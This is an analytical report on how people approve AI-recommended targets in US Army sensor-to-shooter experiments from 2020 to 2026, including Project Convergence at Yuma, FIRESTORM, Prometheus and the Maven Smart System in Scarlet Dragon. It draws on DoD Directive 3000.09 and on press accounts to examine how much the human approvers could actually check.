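# Human approval of AI-recommended targets in US Army sensor-to-shooter experiments

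## How an Army fire mission is approved, and what the terms mean

Since 2020 the United States Army has run experiments in which software picks out possible targets in sensor data, recommends a weapon for each and passes the order to a firing unit within seconds. The Army says a person approved every engagement. Disagreement about the experiments is mostly about what that person was deciding, what they could check, and how long they had.

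Most of the experiments belong to two series that began in 2020, Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon. Project Convergence is the Army's series of large experiments linking sensors, software and weapons. The first, at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, featured FIRESTORM, software that recommends which weapon should engage a target. Scarlet Dragon is an exercise series started by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its use of the Maven Smart System during the exercises. Maven is software that combines sensor data, highlights possible targets and routes strike requests through the chain of command.

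Both series speed up a procedure that artillery units carried out by voice radio for decades, and that older procedure is the natural baseline for judging them.

### A conventional call for fire

In direct fire, a tank gunner or rifleman aims at a target he can see. Artillery mostly uses indirect fire, in which the crew cannot see the target, which may be behind a ridge or 20 kilometres away. The crew aims the gun using a direction and elevation that someone else has calculated. It therefore depends on others to know what it is shooting at, and the Army divides the decision to fire among several roles.

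Suppose an observer with an infantry company sees two armoured vehicles halted at the edge of a wood. The observer, usually an artillery soldier attached to the company, radios a call for fire in a fixed order: who is calling and for what kind of mission, where the target is, what it is, and how to engage it. The receiving station reads each part back, which catches a misheard grid reference but not a misidentified vehicle. Unless a drone is overhead, nobody further along the chain sees the vehicles, so everyone relies on the observer's identification of them.

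The infantry or armour commander (a manoeuvre commander, in Army usage) is also responsible for clearing fires into the unit's area. A fire support officer on the staff handles most of this, checking where friendly troops are. Under a tight arrangement, the observer waits for explicit approval of each request. Under a looser one, the observer calls the artillery directly while the headquarters listens in and approves by staying silent.

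At the fire direction centre, which controls the guns, a fire direction officer decides whether to accept the mission and how to fire it. Soldiers plot the target and check it against unit boundaries, no-fire areas and other lines commanders have drawn on the map. The officer issues a fire order naming the guns, shell, fuze and number of rounds, and the centre computes and checks the firing data. Airspace staff, often at a higher headquarters, confirm that no friendly aircraft will cross the path of the shells. If friendly troops are within about 600 metres of the target, by the long-standing artillery rule, the observer must add the warning "danger close".

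Last, the section chief at each gun checks that the crew has set the right data and gives the order to fire. The observer watches the first rounds land, sends corrections, and then calls for the full volume of fire or ends the mission. Anyone who sees a danger can halt the firing by calling "check firing".

No single person in this sequence approves the whole attack. The observer vouches for the target, the manoeuvre commander's staff for the safety of friendly forces, the fire direction officer for the choice of guns and ammunition, and the section chief for the settings on one gun. The sequence already used software before 2020. Since the 1990s, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the Army's artillery computer network, has carried many of these messages, run many of the map checks and recommended weapons.

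### What the commander decides in advance

The commander and staff make many targeting decisions before any target appears. *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision Making Process*, a chapter of an older Army manual, sets out a cycle of four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. During the decide function, the commander and staff rank high-payoff targets, which are targets the enemy's loss of which would help the commander's plan succeed. They also prepare two documents that govern what happens when such a target appears.

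Target selection standards are the minimum requirements a report must meet before a unit may attack based on it. They cover how accurately the target is located, its posture (stationary or moving) and how recently it was located. For instance, a commander might accept a report of a stationary mortar located to within 150 metres in the past half hour. A report that falls short counts only as a "target indicator", and units do not attack based on it. The commander also approves the attack guidance matrix, which lists which targets to attack, how, when and with what desired effect.

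When a sensor later finds something, staff compare the report with the standards, and the unit attacks if the report meets them. Before handing the target to a firing unit, staff validate it by reviewing which sensor detected it, how accurate that sensor is, when it detected the target, and the target's posture. These checks concern the quality of the report, so a recent, precisely located report of a tank would pass even if the object were a wooden decoy, unless someone had reason to doubt the description.

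The same chapter provides for a sensor-to-shooter link. With the manoeuvre commander's authority, a sensor may pass a high-payoff target straight to a firing unit, which is useful against critical targets that will soon move. The Army thus had a way to shorten the chain of approval well before it had software that could recognise a vehicle in an image. Commanders did not personally inspect each target before the experiments. The experiments differed in the source of the identification. Previously, a trained observer, or a radar that traced shells back to the gun that fired them, identified targets under guidance the commander had given in advance. In the experiments, image-recognition software did part of the observer's work.

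### Four judgments in one approval

The word "approval" can cover any of four judgments:

- The object is what the observer or the software reports: a tank and not a tractor, and an enemy tank and not a friendly one.
- An attack on it would be lawful. Under the law of war, forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. They may not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.
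- It is worth attacking now, given the commander's priorities, the ammunition left and what firing would give away about the guns' position.
- This weapon should do it.

In a conventional mission, the observer makes the first judgment. The observer and the commander share the second, with a military lawyer advising on many planned strikes. The commander settles most of the third in advance, through the high-payoff target list and the attack guidance matrix. The fire direction officer makes the fourth.

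The judgments depend on one another. A strike on a vehicle parked beside houses may be lawful with one guided rocket and unlawful with a salvo of unguided shells, so a person who rules on lawfulness before anyone has chosen the weapon has answered only part of the question. If someone misidentifies the object, every later judgment rests on that mistake, however carefully it is made. When a single "accept" button covers all four judgments, a record that a soldier pressed it does not show which of them the soldier made.

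### Nomination, pairing and the loop

Target nomination means proposing that a detected object be treated as a target. The older manual uses the term more narrowly, for targets that a unit puts forward for attack by aircraft, long-range missiles or other means that a higher headquarters may control. Aided target recognition software assists with nomination by marking and classifying possible targets in sensor images for a person to judge. Target pairing means matching a target to the weapon that should engage it. An approver is the person who accepts or rejects a nomination, a pairing or both. Accepting a nomination mainly concerns the first two judgments, while accepting a pairing mainly concerns the fourth.

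A decision-support system is software that only offers information or recommendations, which a person can accept or reject. Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage. Sources use different start and end points, so their figures often are not comparable.

A system with a human in the loop cannot engage until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop can engage by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Both terms describe when a person has to act, but not what that person must know. An approver who sees a map symbol and the name of a gun is as much in the loop as one who has studied ten minutes of video. That gap is the reason for the rival standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to have real and not only formal control over an attack. It is also the reason for the interest in automation bias, the tendency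 to rely on a recommendation more than its reliability warrants.

Officials also use "human in the loop" in more than one way. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, which it has not released. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June, in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as those "in which a human initiates actions" and anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Software that nominates a target unprompted and then waits for a person to approve it fits the first description poorly, although it could not fire without that person. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" but did not specify which decisions are critical.

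### Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomy in weapons has no general rule that a human must be in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version of the main document, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was in force during the 2020 experiment, with administrative changes from 2017. Its central provision is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "shall be designed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

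In January 2023 the Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changing only "shall" to "will" in this provision. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, described the core of the policy as unchanged. The provision requires developers to design systems that allow judgment, but it does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate", at which step, or over which targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the new text still did not clarify the term.

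The rules for particular kinds of weapon confirm that a person need not approve each engagement. Both versions class a weapon system as autonomous if it can select targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. The Department of Defense's 2012 rules let forces use such systems under human supervision, and without senior review, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against saturation attacks or attacks that left little time to respond, but not to select humans as targets. The 2023 rules limit this exemption to materiel targets and extend it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

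The closest thing to an in-the-loop rule is the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is exempt from the senior review. It is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over selection. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. In 2023 it changed the word to "identification", which is closer to what recognition software does.

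It also defined a "specific target group" for the first time. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, so a single decision can cover many vehicles, but a model of tank does not. A commander who approves a type of vehicle in advance by listing it in an attack guidance matrix has therefore not selected a target, as the directive uses the term, by that act alone. If software then chose and engaged vehicles of that type by itself, the weapon would be autonomous and would need the senior review unless an exemption or an earlier approval covered it.

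The rules on interfaces are the most concrete part for the approver at a screen. In both versions, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions", and must give feedback on the system's status. The 2023 version adds that the technology and data sources should be transparent to relevant personnel, who should also be able to audit and explain them. Neither version sets a minimum time for a decision.

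It is less certain how far these rules apply to the Army's experiments. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. The directive's definition of "fielding" also leaves out tests, exercises and experiments, so the review before fielding does not apply to a weapon that the Army uses only in those. The human-judgment provision still applies to such a weapon, because the directive also covers design, development and testing.

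A third version of the directive may already exist. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each engagement. Systems that agencies adopt must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June 2026 still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as current policy, so that standard covers the Army's experiments from 2020 until at least that month.

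## What people approved at Yuma in 2020

The Army ran the first Project Convergence at Yuma from 11 August to 18 September 2020 and held live demonstrations for visitors on 21 and 23 September. Koester (2020), in *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*, reported more than 100 senior Army leaders in the audience. The Army flew in reporters on the second day. Most of the public detail about who approved what comes from those two days.

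C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) describes the visitors watching from a small warehouse with eight large screens at the front. The upper four showed live video from the range, and the lower four showed software including the Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map of friendly and enemy forces. Below the screens, ten Army operators ran the action from their own monitors. Ryan McCarthy, then Secretary of the Army, said he had paid more attention to the operators, who were "simulating a tactical operation", than to the video. The scenario was set in 2035 and followed an invasion through three phases: penetrating the enemy's air defences, breaking up its remaining long-range systems, and sending ground vehicles through the gap.

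### From the satellite to the cannon

The opening engagement of the 23 September demonstration is the best documented in public sources. C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military electronics, described the software used from start to finish, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* added details about some of the people involved.

Satellites in low Earth orbit photographed the range and detected launchers for anti-aircraft missiles. Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* quotes Willie Nelson, who led space projects at Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation headquarters, as saying that tasking military and intelligence satellites still took "human intervention". Whoever chose the area to photograph limited what the software could find, but did so before there was any target to approve.

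The images went to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles (about 2,100 kilometres) from Yuma. The station was a stand-in for TITAN, a terminal the Army was still developing. An AI system there called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets. Before such software, three analysts would separately study the photograph, the radio intercept and the radar image, then decide together whether they showed a target. Other specialists then matched the targets with weapons. Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (2020) describes that older process and an earlier test in Germany in which Prometheus did the analysts' part. Nelson presented this as a way to save labour while keeping the human decision-makers in place. It did, but it also removed several people who used to examine the raw evidence before a decision-maker saw the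 result.

Prometheus's output still passed through a person at Lewis-McChord, the TITAN operator, who sent a target data message to Yuma, according to Aviation Week. This was the first point at which someone could have stopped a false detection, but it is unclear whether the operator's job included judging detections or only forwarding them. One recorded task in this part of the chain was clerical. The ground terminal produced eight-digit map references, while the Army's artillery computer network needed ten digits. A soldier told Breaking Defense that until engineers finished a software patch, "the operator has to go in there and add a zero." Adding zeros changes the format of a reference without making it more accurate (eight digits locate a point to within ten metres, ten digits to within one), so a soldier could edit every target's coordinates without checking anything about the target.

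In some engagements, operators could also send a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. C4ISRNET does not say that they did so for the opening shot. A later shot at a mock BM-30 rocket launcher suggests how this worked. Fox News reported that operators at Lewis-McChord found the launcher and passed its location to a helicopter at Yuma. The helicopter used a small drone to scout ahead and find the launcher, and a cannon then hit it from 56 kilometres away.

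A second look of this kind provides new evidence, which studying the first image for longer cannot. But that second look may not have been made by a person. Maj. Gen. John George, whose command ran the Army's research laboratories, told Fox News that the drone itself carried automated target recognition "to determine the target". If the operators relied on that result, they were using one recognition program to check another.

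The target then appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit map at Yuma without anyone typing it in. Users could pull up specific images and live video "as needed". These were the approvers' main chance to see the object for themselves, but neither C4ISRNET nor any other outlet reports whether they looked at them.

FIRESTORM ran inside the same map. It weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats, then recommended a weapon in a pop-up message. For the first shot, it recommended the Extended Range Cannon, a prototype self-propelled howitzer. The operators approved the recommendation, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. According to the Army, the time from sensor data to firing order had fallen to about 20 seconds.

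The cannon's crew came last. They could have held fire because of a danger at the gun, but they could not see the target and had no independent way to question it.

FIRESTORM also took over work that people used to do between these steps. It kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have sorted out by telephone. It also chose weapons whose shells would not cross the path of aircraft; in a conventional mission, airspace staff clear the route. Army engineers had expected to retype some information from one system into another, but found that they could automate the transfer. Each of these changes saved time and removed a chance for a person to notice something odd.

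It is also unclear who decided that the target was worth attacking. In Germany, a pairing program called SHOT applied priorities that people had set, and commanders then accepted or rejected its fire plan in the artillery network. *Project Convergence*, by Gen. John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, and Lt. Col. Richard Hagner, an officer on his staff, says that FIRESTORM itself determined the priority of each target at Yuma, but not whose ranking it followed. If a commander had approved a high-payoff target list beforehand, FIRESTORM was applying that commander's guidance. If its developers had written the ranking, the operator who clicked "yes" was the first person in the chain with authority to ask whether the target was worth attacking.

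### The gunner and the drones

Approval worked differently in the armoured trucks and Humvees that stood in for future combat vehicles. Each had a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that a soldier inside aims with a screen and a joystick. Electric motors already moved the gun, so FIRESTORM could send it a target's position and turn it to point there, a feature called "slew to cue". The gunner then looked through the sights, decided whether to fire and pulled the trigger. "He makes the call," Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, the director of Project Convergence, said in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*.

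The gunner both confirmed the identification and fired the weapon. He had an advantage over the operators in the warehouse because he could check the software's report independently. He saw the object at the moment of firing, through a sensor that had played no part in the original detection. If the software had labeled a rock as a tank, he could see the mistake and hold fire.

The gunner's check was also limited. The software aimed the gun, so confirming one tank would not show him whether FIRESTORM had missed another. FIRESTORM had also chosen his vehicle for the job. The sights could help him judge what the object was and, to some extent, whether anyone was near it, but they were little help in judging whether another weapon would have been better.

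Artillery crews never see their targets, so someone else has to identify the target visually, as a gunner does through his sights. Coffman told Breaking Defense that before any fire mission "a human must confirm that those are enemy or a threat". Read strictly, that rule requires a person to judge what the object is as well as which weapon to use. An operator in the warehouse could identify the object from a satellite image or drone video, but not from a symbol on the map, which only shows what the software concluded.

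It is harder to tell whether soldiers using the drones at Yuma were approving AI-recommended targets. Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020) reports that soldiers with a smartphone version of the map could take temporary control of a passing drone, point its sensors and order it to strike. A soldier doing this would be looking for a target himself, so he would not need to approve one from another source. But some of the Gray Eagles, the Army's large armed drones, carried a payload called Dead Center, which processed data on board to identify threats and did not need to send the raw data back to a command post.

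In one demonstration, a Gray Eagle drone identified a threat and attacked it by, in C4ISRNET's words, "ordering the other drone to drop a glide munition". C4ISRNET reports that the Army kept a human in the loop for all engagements that used AI, so a person presumably approved the attack, but it does not say at what point. What that person saw matters more here than in the cannon shot, because the system could work without sending its pictures to anyone.

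### Where the accounts differ

Journalists who covered the demonstrations placed the human decision at different points in the process. *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, published in *Signal*, the magazine of the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, reported that a human approved the targets, machine learning chose the weapon, and a human then confirmed the weapon's release. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, described a satellite-to-howitzer demonstration two days earlier in which a human "finally became involved" only after the software had identified the target, ranked it and picked the howitzer.

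| Account | What it describes | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AFCEA | The exercise in general, from a briefing on 23 September | Once to approve the target, and again after the pairing to confirm the weapon's release |
| Stars and Stripes | A satellite-to-howitzer demonstration on 21 September | After the pairing: "a commander" decides to strike and the gun crew fires |
| C4ISRNET | The opening engagement on 23 September | After the pairing: operators approve FIRESTORM's choice, a step that takes "just a few clicks" |
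| Aviation Week | The opening engagement on 23 September | An operator in Washington State sends the target message, and a fire command goes from Yuma to the cannon |
| Fox News | FIRESTORM in general, from an interview with George | After the pairing: a human operator says which weapon fires |

Some of the disagreement between these accounts is only apparent. C4ISRNET places FIRESTORM in the opening engagement, while Aviation Week first mentions it in the second phase, with the 56-kilometre shot. Aviation Week's short description of the opening shot leaves out how the weapon was matched to the target, and Stars and Stripes also reports that FIRESTORM chose the howitzer in the satellite engagement on the earlier day. Stars and Stripes credits FIRESTORM with recognising the target too, but this is probably a simplification, because Coffman described FIRESTORM and the AI hub in Washington State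 as distinct systems, and C4ISRNET attributes the recognition to Prometheus.

The "commander" in one account and the "operators" in another could be the same people, or the operators may have been acting on a commander's orders. Neither outlet gives enough detail to tell which. The difference would matter in a real headquarters, where a commander is responsible for a strike in a way that a keyboard operator is not.

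*Signal* describes two confirmations where others describe a single approval, but both accounts could be right if *Signal* included people outside the warehouse. The TITAN operator who sent the target message may have approved the target, and the operators at Yuma may then have confirmed the weapon. A reporter at Yuma would have seen only the second step. Or the confirmation of "release" could be the gun crew firing, which *Stars and Stripes* also mentions. "A few clicks" could also include two approvals, one after the other, on the same screen.

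The order of events is harder to reconcile. *Signal* reports that a person approved the target before the software picked a weapon, while *Stars and Stripes* reports that no person was involved until after the software had picked one. Both can be right only if the procedure changed between the two days or between engagements, or if someone in Washington State approved the target without the reporter seeing it. Otherwise, one of the writers simplified the sequence.

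*Signal*'s account paraphrases what officials said at a press briefing and is not based on watching people at work. Its writer also seems to have misheard one term. The article quotes Coffman on "[air defense artillery] target recognition", with the brackets marking an editor's insertion, where C4ISRNET quotes him as saying "aided target recognition". The error does not discredit the rest of the article, but it is a reason not to rely on *Signal* alone as evidence of a two-step procedure. Coffman's statement that a human must confirm the enemy before a fire mission gives some support for that procedure, though he was describing the rule and not a particular engagement. He also told reporters that once the software had located targets, "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." By this account, approval came after identification, but it could have come before or after the pairing.

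The order affects what the approver is deciding. An approver who sees the target before the software proposes a weapon has to consider what the object is. If the target and weapon appear together, the approver receives a finished plan and may treat the identification as settled, but can judge whether using that weapon on that target would be lawful. Two confirmations in *Signal*'s order would allow both judgments. The accounts more strongly support a single approval at Yuma, after FIRESTORM made its recommendation and before the cannon fired.

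### Who the approvers were

C4ISRNET's phrase "10 Army operators" is the closest any outlet comes to identifying the approvers. It could mean soldiers or civilians, since the Army employs many civilians and had scientists from its own laboratories on site throughout.

Soldiers were present. Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, put attendance over the whole event at more than 800 soldiers and civilians. Koester quotes Coffman describing "scientists, engineers and Soldiers putting their hands on equipment". Stars and Stripes reported that soldiers fired the cannon, and a soldier explained the missing zero to Breaking Defense.

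However, AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) said that at the next Project Convergence soldiers would "get their hands on the system and provide feedback for the first time". If this is literally true, no soldier operated FIRESTORM in 2020, and the people who approved its recommendations were developers or other civilians. But "for the first time" may apply mainly to the feedback, in which case soldiers approved recommendations at Yuma but nobody formally collected their opinions. "Soldiers" may also mean only those from combat units, not uniformed staff of the Army's modernisation offices.

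The last reading fits best with what Murray said during the exercise. Defense News' *Army conducting digital Louisiana Maneuvers in Arizona desert* (2020) reports his estimate that roughly 500 people were at Yuma, most of them data collectors, for a platoon-sized operation (a few dozen soldiers). An operational headquarters would not take part until 2021. Murray had wanted one of the Army's new Multi-Domain Task Forces, which combine long-range weapons with intelligence, cyber and space specialists, but the schedules clashed. So whoever sat at the ten monitors was not the staff of an operational headquarters doing its usual job, which is consistent with McCarthy's word "simulating".

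Defense News reported that the task force's intelligence, cyber and space battalion managed the station in Washington State and passed targets to a "fire control element" at Yuma. If soldiers from that battalion were at the terminal, the person who forwarded Prometheus's detections came from a unit that would do the same work in a war. The people who approved the shots probably did not come from such a unit.

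The Army's own publications do not make clear who approved targets. The U.S. Army's article on FIRESTORM quotes Ketula Patel, whose branch developed it, and Marc Sanzari, a computer scientist on the project, but nobody who used it. Alkana (2020), in *U.S. Army Network Cross Functional Team displays full-force network lethality technologies*, identifies some operators in a "network operations cell", but their job was to keep the radio network running. Koester and Lacdan describe the demonstrations without saying who approved a target. None of these writers gives the rank, unit or training of anyone who accepted or rejected a recommendation.

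An account from the proving ground on DVIDS, the Pentagon's service for distributing news and images, called the event "essentially a combined developmental and operational test" and mentioned test officers from all the proving ground's divisions. A live-fire range normally has safety staff who can stop any shot. If Yuma followed that practice, some of the people with the strongest power to halt an engagement were outside the simulated chain of command.

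Who approved the targets affects how much the demonstrations can show about human control. A developer who helped write FIRESTORM knows which recommendations to distrust and has good reason to want the demonstration to run smoothly. A fire direction officer from a combat unit would know artillery far better but would barely know the software, so a developer's approvals are poor evidence of how such an officer would behave, and vice versa.

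### Software still in development

FIRESTORM in 2020 was a laboratory project with no formal place in the Army's procurement plans. Murray and Hagner write that during the exercise it rose from level 3 to level 6 on the government's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Level 3 is roughly a laboratory proof of concept and level 6 a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

Engineers at Yuma revised the code every night. Aviation Week describes them rewriting algorithms on site in heat of 105 degrees Fahrenheit (about 41 Celsius). Maj. Gen. Peter Gallagher, who led the Army's network modernisation, called his part of the exercise "definitely improvised mode" in Breaking Defense's *'Improvised Mode'* (2020). He said much of the equipment had probably never connected to anything outside a laboratory before June. The frequent revisions helped the engineers but made things harder for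 anyone approving the results, because operators learn when to distrust a program by watching it fail, and what they learned one day may not apply to the next morning's version.

The choice of weapons was simple by later standards. AFCEA's 2021 article says that FIRESTORM had "only one so-called decision node" in 2020, apparently meaning a single place in the system where it gave such advice. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) describes the planned format for the visitor days as two sensors, two shooters and two targets, and Murray told Defense News that the sensors and shooters numbered "less than a handful". An operator choosing between two weapons could easily check the pairing. However, Patel said in 2021 that her team had no quantified data on whether FIRESTORM picked the best weapon and would produce some from simulations in the following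 fiscal year.

Target recognition worried the Army more. "Aided target recognition, it's brittle," Coffman told reporters, and he asked for more training data and more work on recognition from vehicles moving over rough ground. In machine learning, a brittle system performs well on images like those in its training set but fails, sometimes badly, on others. The Army had gathered more than 3.5 million images of friendly and enemy vehicles for training. An Army official told C4ISRNET that the accuracy of Prometheus was still improving. McCarthy compared the demonstration to a fourth repetition and suggested that reporters come back for the four-hundredth. Identifying the object was also the part of the decision that an approver would find hardest to check from a map.

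The network also limited what approvers could check. It was essentially the one the Army was designing for a tactical brigade, and Army leaders said it was not meant for Yuma's long distances or scarce bandwidth. Live video takes up far more bandwidth than a target's type and coordinates, so a crowded network is likely to degrade the video first. No outlet reports how often the video was available to an operator who wanted it.

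Several shots on 23 September went wrong. Roque (2020), who watched for the defence publisher Janes, reported "multiple misfires" and rising tension in the room as people asked whether the network was to blame. C4ISRNET later obtained explanations for two misses. In the attack by the pair of Gray Eagles, the drone that had found the target lost its connection and could not guide its partner's glide munition. In the other, a new artillery shell landed beside its target and failed to explode. Neither miss counts against the approvers' judgment, because no operator had approved the wrong target and no approver could have caught the faults beforehand.

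The demonstrations did little to test that judgment. The targets were mock-ups that the Army had placed on its own range, so the people approving them did not face the usual risk of killing a civilian or hitting a friendly unit that the software had mistaken for an enemy. Coffman said the purpose was to move information from sensor to weapon faster. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, a later discussion with Army leaders, one of them recalled that the 2020 event began with the single use case of cutting the time between seeing a target and firing at it.

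No published account of the two days mentions a test of the operators' judgment or any recommendation that an operator rejected. Such a test would have needed some false detections, for example from decoys or civilian trucks among the mock launchers, and a count of how many the operators rejected.

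## What people approved in Army experiments from 2021 to 2026

Operational units joined the experiments from 2021, so soldiers who might approve strikes in a war could begin approving them in tests. But less detail about the approvals became public. Reporters at Yuma had followed individual shots from the satellite to the cannon. Most later information comes from briefings and Army articles, in which officials describe the procedure but rarely a particular engagement.

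### Project Convergence 2021

The 82nd Airborne Division sent its commander, his staff and parts of a brigade to the second Project Convergence in autumn 2021. A Multi-Domain Task Force, the kind of unit Murray had wanted at Yuma, also took part. When Army leaders later presented the findings at CSIS, Lt. Gen. James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, said the experiment had grown from about 30 technologies to more than 110.

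The Army planned to make FIRESTORM's recommendations more elaborate. Patel, the program manager, told AFCEA before the exercise that the software would have many more "decision-aid nodes", which would let her team check whether it was following its decision tree and whether the tree led to the right weapon. To judge a recommendation, she said, "You need to look at all of those factors". Such a review sounds more suited to an analyst working afterwards than to the person approving the recommendation at the time.

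Patel also said FIRESTORM would not be used for direct fire, so a tank commander who saw a target would engage it as he thought best. If a platoon had more targets than it could handle, the software would bring in other units' weapons. It could also warn a crew about targets beyond the crew's line of sight. If the Army followed this plan, most people who received the software's recommendations in 2021, unlike the gunners at Yuma, could not see the target.

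In its preview, AFCEA said that soldiers would use FIRESTORM and give feedback on it. At CSIS, Richardson said that soldiers had given "great feedback" on the new equipment and had combined devices in ways the designers had not expected. He did not mention FIRESTORM or what soldiers thought of approving its choices. The Army may hold better evidence, because more than 300 analysts and data collectors worked on the experiment, using methods that included system logs and observation of how soldiers used the technology. Col. Toby Magsig, who ran the exercise, said the Army had passed its insights to commanders at the secret and top-secret levels.

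Magsig said commanders used pictures sent over the network to decide whether to fire. The pictures competed for bandwidth with constant position reports from vehicles and units, which on some days took up 96 per cent of it. Commanders had live video in the last war, he said, but in the next he expected them to decide from "small amounts of data" that gave them enough comfort and trust to proceed. A single image may be enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people are moving around the vehicle. A commander can also feel comfortable with a picture that is wrong or out of date.

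When the services connected their map displays, some graphics changed as they passed from one to another. In Magsig's example, a green box on a Navy screen became a red box on an Army one, which meant something very different. An approver who saw only the Army's map would have had no reason to doubt the red box.

Gary Lambert, who led the data collection, said that soldiers had asked why an algorithm had falsely classified a target and had rewritten code between runs. He did not say whether an approver spotted such errors before deciding to fire or an analyst found them afterwards. In a test of ground robots, soldiers told the robots what types of target to find. The robots searched by themselves, and algorithms on board identified the enemy and the best weapon and sent that information back. Richardson did not describe the approval step in this test.

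### Scarlet Dragon and the Maven workflow

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of the XVIII Airborne Corps' home base in North Carolina, and a Marine missile unit struck it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. In 2024, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said the pass by then took less than one minute. Army Times does not report whether either figure includes the time anyone spent deciding.

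The best public description of the approval process is in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her team interviewed members of the corps and watched a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that the Maven Smart System first highlights possible targets in images from military and commercial satellites. Intelligence analysts review what it highlights. Decision-makers then choose targets, and the software sends the request through the chain of command for approval. After a unit fires, analysts examine the damage.

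The exercises also rehearse the steps between the review and the shot. The staff narrow the candidates down to "lawful valid targets", rank them and assign them to firing units. Probasco does not say who makes the legal judgment or how much of the ranking the software does, but her account separates the work much more clearly than any account of Yuma. Analysts judge what the object is, and other people decide whether to attack it. Whoever gives approval at the end of this process endorses the work of several people as well as the output of a program.

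Having several people handle a target in turn protects against some errors, provided the later ones can see the evidence. Maven adjusts its interface and restricts data according to each user's role and clearance. This lets allies share the system without seeing everything in it, but it also means two people handling the same target may see different things. Probasco left out operational details because US forces were still using the system, so what the final approver sees on screen is not public.

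The corps did publish one comparison of people and software at the analyst's step. In October 2021, Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led its work on AI targeting, described a recent test to an online audience. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his figures:

| Who did the identifying | Result |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 44 per cent |
| People alone | About 85 per cent |
| People told by the software where to look | Over 95 per cent |

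The work took about an hour with the software, compared with more than 320 minutes before. An analyst could go straight to the places the software had picked out instead of searching 700 square kilometres of imagery.

The magazine calls the first two figures "precision", which in machine learning means the share of detections that are correct. If it uses the word in that sense, more than half of the software's detections were false, and the analysts' main job was to reject them. The magazine may instead mean the share of real targets found, but that fits the results less well, because analysts who looked only where the software pointed could not have found 95 per cent of the targets if it had found only 44 per cent. If the figures do measure precision, they do not show how many targets the software missed, and an analyst who relied on its tips would have had little chance of finding those.

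The result supports keeping an analyst in the chain. The test did not cover the officer who approves the strike, so it is weaker evidence about that role. The magazine does not give the number of images or the types of target, and the figures describe software from 2021. Probasco reports that soldiers later noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Later reports on Scarlet Dragon by Army Times and the Pentagon give no newer recognition rates.

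Probasco reports that a corps cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. She does not specify what the corps measured. The older cell also faced an enemy that moved and hid, while the corps was attacking practice targets. Even if the comparison is fair, it does not show that 20 people did all the checking that 2,000 used to do. Many of the 2,000 may have been collecting and passing on information that Maven now handles. It is also unclear how many of the 20 were reviewing images and how many could approve a strike.

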